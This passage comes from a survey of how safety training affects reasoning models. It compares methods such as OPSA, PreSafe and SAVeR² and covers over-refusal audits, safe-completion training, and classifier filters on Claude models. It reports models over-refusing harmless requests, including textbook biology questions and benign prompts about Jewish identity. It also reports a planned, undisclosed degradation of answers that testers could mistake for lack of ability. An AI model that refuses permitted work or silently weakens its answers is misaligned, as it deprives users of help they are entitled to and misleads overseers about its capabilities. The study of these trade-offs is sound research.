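where x is the prompt and c the added instruction. In practice, the researchers average this with the divergence in the opposite direction. For harmless prompts, c encourages a helpful answer. Where the two models already agree, the divergence is near zero and training changes little. On harmful prompts, the disagreement is again greatest in the first ten tokens.

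The method works only if the instruction makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. They trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher success rates led to fewer harmful replies after training.

The table compares OPSA with SafeChain and ThinkSafe on GPQA scores and on the share of prompts refused from WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts drawn from WildJailbreak. This is the fairest comparison available because all three methods used prompts from the same source and updated all the parameters. The original models refused at most 0.5% of WildBenign.

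| Model | GPQA before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | WildBenign refused, ThinkSafe | WildBenign refused, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.0% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1% | 31.4% | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8% | 56.4% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.5% | 31.6% | 27.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
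| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 45.5% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

OPSA kept GPQA scores within about two points of the original in all five models and beat ThinkSafe in each. Four of the five also gave fewer harmful replies with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. But OPSA did not remove the safety tax, since MATH500 and GSM8K scores fell in every model. The drops were under two points in most models, but Qwen3-0.6B lost 11.6 points on MATH500 and 7.1 on GSM8K. OPSA's average over five tests rose above the original's in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B only because programming scores went up.

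The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the test. After OPSA training, the five models refused 0% to 5.2% of the safe XSTest prompts but 7.6% to 20.8% of the WildBenign prompts, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed most of the over-refusal.

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to learning from fresh replies, but other differences may contribute. OPSA used an instruction chosen from 30 candidates, gave the teacher a second instruction for harmless prompts, and learned from the teacher's full probability distribution at each position instead of one sampled token.

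The comparison also suggests that LoRA did much to limit the loss in the earlier ThinkSafe results. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-1.7B's GPQA score by about one point with LoRA and by six with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also reduced harmful replies on HarmBench further, to 8.8% compared with 28.7% for LoRA. The batch size differed too, so LoRA may not account for the whole gap.

### Deciding before reasoning

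Many reasoning models behave more safely when they don't reason. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied with 70.9% of the requests in StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts, when it reasoned, but with only 3.1% when its reasoning trace was switched off. Skipping the trace also reduces accuracy. The model's AIME score fell from 50.0% to 19.3%, and *The Zero-Step Thinking* also reported a drop in accuracy for the same model. In March 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed PreSafe, which trains a model to make the safety decision before it starts reasoning.

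The researchers first take a safe model, such as a reasoning model with its trace switched off, and record which requests it refuses. They train a small classifier to predict these decisions and use it to assign every training prompt a probability of refusal. They then add a temporary output to the reasoning model that predicts this probability from the model's representation of the prompt alone. The prediction error is also used to update the model, so that its representation of a prompt comes to encode the safety decision. At the same time, the model learns by imitating example responses to refuse about 5,000 harmful prompts directly and answer about 3,000 harmless ones with full reasoning. The researchers use LoRA throughout and remove the temporary output after training.

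R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's compliance with harmful StrongReject requests fell from 66.0% to 5.4%. A different model judged compliance for the 70.9% figure. The model's GPQA score rose from 42.2% to 46.3%, while its AIME score fell from 50.0% to 46.0%. Its refusal rate on everyday Alpaca requests rose from 4.0% to 11.4%. Across six models, this rate was between 7.0% and 13.8% after training, and it fell in the two Qwen3 models.

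The GPQA gain probably has little to do with PreSafe, since SafeChain training also raised the same model's score, to 46.1%, in the same study. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained without the temporary output, compliance with WildJailbreak prompts rose from 18.8% to 53.6%, so the early decision clearly helps safety. They report no exam scores for that version, so the harmless examples and LoRA alone might have protected the model's reasoning just as well.

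### Rewards that can be checked

Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid imitating text from other sources, because the model learns from its own attempts. SAVeR² (November 2026), by Sun and colleagues, first briefly trains the model to imitate a stronger model's safety reasoning and refusals on 100 harmful prompts. The researchers then sample several replies to each candidate training prompt, drop the prompts the model already handles well, and favor those of medium difficulty.

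In the main stage, GPT-4o scores each reply to a harmful prompt on whether the trace includes a safety assessment, whether anything in the output is harmful, whether the trace and reply are consistent, and whether the reply contains useful advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but they are less certain than the rewards for the mathematics and programming problems in the same training, where a program can check the answer or run the code.

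A further step is meant to protect reasoning. Let g_s be the gradient for the safety objective and g_r the one for the reasoning problems. If their dot product is negative, a step towards safety would make reasoning worse, so the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

With g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2), which no longer opposes g_r. Sun and colleagues prove that this removes the loss except for an error that grows with the square of the step size. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training data, so other skills could still suffer.

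R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score stayed at 56.7% on AIME and rose from 92.8% to 93.1% on MATH500, but fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Sun and colleagues did not test GPQA. On MMLU, this model gained about two points, while versions with 1.5, 14 and 671 billion parameters lost one to three points. Without the gradient step, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH500 and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, so the step may have helped a little with mathematics but did not prevent the loss in programming.

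These exam scores appear to come from a model that over-refuses heavily. Its safety scores match those of the version that was trained without rewards for answering harmless prompts and refused almost half of such prompts. Sun and colleagues list no exam scores for the version trained with those rewards. That version still refused 39% of the test prompts from FalseReject, the dataset that supplied its harmless training data.

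### Which results can be compared

The table compares the methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the score before and after safety training. Lower scores are better in the last two columns.

| Method and model | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful replies on StrongReject | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B | 39.9 → 37.9 | 81.4 → 65.6 | 62.0 → 1.3 | – |
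| ThinkSafe, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.7 → 45.2 | 90.2 → 91.9 | 63.6 → 41.9 | 1.2 → 0.4 (XSTest) |
| OPSA, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 → 45.5 | 89.7 → 88.1 | 43.7 → 8.8 | 0.5 → 8.1 (WildBenign) |
| PreSafe, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.2 → 46.3 | 89.8 → 90.7 | 66.0 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 11.4 (Alpaca) |
| SAVeR², R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 92.8 → 93.1 | 47.9 → 1.0 | 4.7 → 47.7 (three sets) |

The table cannot be used to rank the methods. Three rows use the same original model, but its rate of harmful replies before training ranges from 47.9% to 66.0% because the researchers used different judges and settings. Its GPQA score before training was 46.7% in one study, 42.2% in another and 54.6% in the tests by Jeung and colleagues. That spread is larger than the effect of any method in the table. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and the one by Fu and colleagues controls for the most variables.

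The methods in the table also differ in how much they improved safety. The model trained with ThinkSafe lost almost no accuracy and over-refused barely more often, but it still gave harmful replies to two-fifths of the StrongReject prompts. The model trained with SAVeR² gave almost no harmful replies and kept its mathematics score, but it refused almost half of the harmless prompts. All of these methods still teach refusal. A developer could combine them with methods that change what the reply contains, such as rationale-only training or safe-completion training, which rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can.

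None of the methods has been shown to remove the loss entirely. Several left one exam score unchanged, but each method that its developers tested widely lowered some other score or made the model refuse more harmless prompts. QLoRA training on rewritten refusals came closest. It made s1.1-7B safe without lowering its exam average, but this result comes from one small model, and Xie and colleagues did not report how many harmless prompts the model refused.

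## Withheld and shortened answers in deployed models

Most of the losses described so far were measured in open models that researchers trained further on about 1,000 safety examples. Companies that sell access to their models mix safety examples with far more examples of mathematics, programming and conversation, which may protect those skills. These companies rarely release the version from before safety training, so outsiders can't run the same before-and-after comparison.

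A high exam score limits how much safety training can have lowered it. The preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, so safety training can have lowered its score by at most 7.1 points. By comparison, training on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score by 23 points. Harder exams don't give such a tight limit, because a model that scores 50% might have scored 70% without safety training.

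### The 2026 audit of released models

The audit that Al Hasan and Biswas published in May 2026 covers only finished models that anyone can download, including ones from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The models replied to prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest and two collections about demographic groups, ToxiGen and BOLD. Two judge models labeled more than seven million replies as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers. The table shows some of the results, based on the main judge's labels.

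| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 1.56% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% | 0.30% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 11.11% | 8.95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.44% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 0.67% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 0.00% | 29.71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0.00% | 13.79% |

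Al Hasan and Biswas give 0.26% as the lowest OR-Bench refusal rate, but their full results show 0.04% for Mistral. Airavata, an Indian model, is an outlier at the high end. Every other model refused less than 12% of the prompts. Across the models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with unsafe answers (−0.03).

These models over-refused much less than the experimental ones. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-7B refused about half of the safe XSTest prompts, whereas the highest rate in the audit was Teuken's 11.11%. However, the audit's XSTest rates may be too low, because they correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the 450 in the full test, not out of the 250 safe ones. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by the wrong total, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, and Teuken refused 20% of the safe prompts.

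Some refusals depended on which group a prompt mentioned. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to reply on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are stable within a model family and that post-training shapes them more than architecture does. The Llama results fit this poorly, because Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the OR-Bench prompts and Llama-3.3-70B only 0.26%. The audit lacks each model's version from before safety training, so it can't separate the effect of safety examples from the effects of everything else the developer did. It also has no exam scores, so it can't measure any loss of accuracy.

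### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers of commercial models publish some refusal rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5*, a LessWrong review of one such card, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in the company's test, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

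In later cards, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and placed Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. However, it found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the coding tool Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Anthropic chose the prompts for these tests, so the 0.23% rate cannot be compared with the rates in the audit. Refusal rates can vary widely with the prompts used. Airavata, for example, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts in one collection and very few in another. A low rate in a system card also describes only the model's own behavior, so it doesn't count prompts blocked by the filters that some services put in front of the model.

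### Rewarding the reply

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned to judge whether a request was safe and then to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the weakness of this approach with a question about what current, battery and wiring would reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. o3 answered in full, but it refused when a user asked for the same details and began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

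OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, the researchers add the written safety policy for the topic to each prompt, and a reasoning model consults it before replying. A judge model removes unsafe replies. The researchers then train the new model to imitate the remaining reasoning and replies when given the prompts without the policy. The examples teach it to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

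The second stage is reinforcement learning. One scorer rates how safe the reply is, s, and another rates how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A severe violation of the policy makes s zero, so the reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. A minor violation only reduces the reward. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

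With invented scores, the incentives look like this.

| Request | Reply | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide exam question | Full solution | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Carbon monoxide exam question | Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Request for a dangerous procedure | Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Request for a dangerous procedure | General overview | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
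| Request for a dangerous procedure | Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that refuses the exam question loses nine-tenths of the reward. The scores are based only on the prompt and the final reply, so the formula doesn't directly reward shorter reasoning either.

The request still matters somewhat. The scorers see it, and OpenAI's policy is to refuse when a user states a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

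The OpenAI researchers trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the replies. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe replies scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

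People compared replies from a safe-completion model and a refusal-trained model to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of the pairs and the other reply more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, also scored higher than o3 on safety and helpfulness, but those two models differ in many other ways.

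The helpfulness scale makes it hard to tell how many more users got an answer. A bare refusal scores 1, and safety advice that leaves the question unanswered scores 2. Much of the gain on malicious prompts could come from better-explained refusals, which OpenAI intended. The main results include no refusal rate for harmless requests and no exam scores. Both models in the controlled comparison had safety training, so the experiment couldn't have measured a safety tax.

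### When leaving something out is a proper answer

GPT-5 answered the question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge with a circuit model that had symbols in place of values. It declined to provide detailed instructions and pointed to the relevant fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets. The reply isn't truncated in the sense of breaking off, but it omits the current the user asked for and would get no marks in an exam. A phrase list would probably label it a refusal, since it opens with "Sorry" and GPT-5 had concluded in its reasoning that "we must refuse politely".

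A reply like this is a proper answer if the missing detail could do real harm and the model says it has left something out. The user then knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere, perhaps from a licensed professional. Treating the carbon monoxide question the same way would be over-refusal, because knowing that 12 grams of carbon yields 28 grams of gas doesn't help anyone poison someone. Multiplying helpfulness by safety cannot settle such cases, because if the safety scorer wrongly rated "28 grams" as dangerous, training would teach the model to leave it out.

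Omissions that the user can't see are harder to defend. Anthropic's launch system card for Fable 5 described limits on how much the model would help with building advanced language models, a passage Willison (2026) highlighted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic planned to make the answers worse without telling the user, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A tester would have seen complete replies and could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability. After widespread criticism, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

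### Filters outside the model

Anthropic restricts Fable 5 mainly through classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for sensitive topics, rather than through trained refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that at launch, when the classifiers flagged a prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering, Anthropic's own apps had a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answer instead. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

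Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company tested Fable 5 with the fallback on because the model's refusals mainly affected GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two other tests. The company also calculated scores that counted every fallback as a failure. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does the same for the model's successor.

| Test | Model | Fallback answers count | Fallback answers count as failures |
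|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The 37.6-point drop on GPQA Diamond is larger than any safety tax that Huang and colleagues measured on that exam, although the filters did not change the model's knowledge. If both scores come from the same run, the filters blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The minimum is 37.6% because each lost mark was a blocked question that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, and the maximum is 44.4% because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly.

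By the same calculation, Opus 4.8 answered at least 84% of the blocked questions correctly. A user with the fallback turned on would have lost little, because the weaker model can also answer most GPQA questions. The switch may reduce performance more on harder tasks. In SRE Bench, the filters diverted 195 of 262 tasks, and 32 of those (16%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the other 67 (42%), though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

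The filters also blocked much easier questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small undated test, put 120 MMLU questions from eight subjects to Fable 5. The filters blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| MMLU subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
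| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes. The filters blocked school biology more often than virology, which the test's author stresses, but with 15 questions in each subject, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Every prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter. The same instruction prevented most trained refusals in the study by Epifantsev and colleagues, but it didn't prevent these blocks.

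Other defenses added around a finished model can also make it refuse more questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested two on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old open model. It refused 1 of 500 MMLU questions without either defense, 372 with a safety reminder in the prompt, and 393 with a method that adjusts its token probabilities as it writes.

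Filters can also interrupt a model partway through a task. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 and reported in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that most refusals on several benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis. In a typical case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A tester who saw only the unfinished transcript might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to stop early.

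Anthropic's current models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so their scores can be compared directly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so Fable's safeguards lowered its score by less than a point. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives only the Mythos score for protein design and for two cybersecurity tests, where the safeguards would probably lower Fable's scores much more.

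### How much over-refusal to accept

The case for blocking some harmless requests rests on unequal costs. Suppose a request has a probability p of serving a harmful purpose. Answering a harmful request causes expected damage H, and blocking a harmless one costs B. Blocking is better on average when

p · H > (1 − p) · B, or p > B / (B + H).

If H is a million times B, blocking makes sense even when only about one request in a million is harmful. A fallback strengthens the case for blocking because the user still gets an answer, which lowers B.

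Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such a person can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. The company judged that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

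*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, argues that users are better off having Fable 5 with broad filters than not having it. If Anthropic had not been able to release it that way, users would have had the weaker Opus model for all of their requests instead of about 5% of them.

The argument is much weaker for questions with textbook answers. H is the extra damage that the model's reply makes possible, and explaining natural selection adds almost nothing to what a would-be attacker can already find. Blocking such a question has a downside and no clear benefit, unless the filter can't yet distinguish it from a dangerous one.

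Anthropic's August 2026 update suggests that most of the blocks were of this kind. The company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, retrained it, and found that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. It reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, the main benefit of the broad filter was an earlier release, and the extra blocks added little protection that a better classifier could not provide.

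Filters sometimes become stricter. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. The AI data company Mercor reported in *Fable 5 is back* that the returning model scored 54.8% on a coding test, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. To cause that drop by itself, the filter would have had to divert about half of all tasks to Opus, assuming the diverted tasks were typical and Opus did as well on them as on the others. Switching models in the middle of a task may also have lowered the score, in which case fewer diversions would explain the drop.

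In September, Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the model's filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

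The remaining restrictions heavily affect biologists. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such work often involves dangerous substances for legitimate reasons. For example, researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

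Anthropic runs verification programs through which life scientists and security teams can apply for access to Mythos or to models with looser filters. This lets the company keep strict filters for the public without blocking every specialist, but researchers have to apply before they can use the stronger model for such work. Until Anthropic approves them, Fable 5.2 still sends many of their biology questions to Opus 5.
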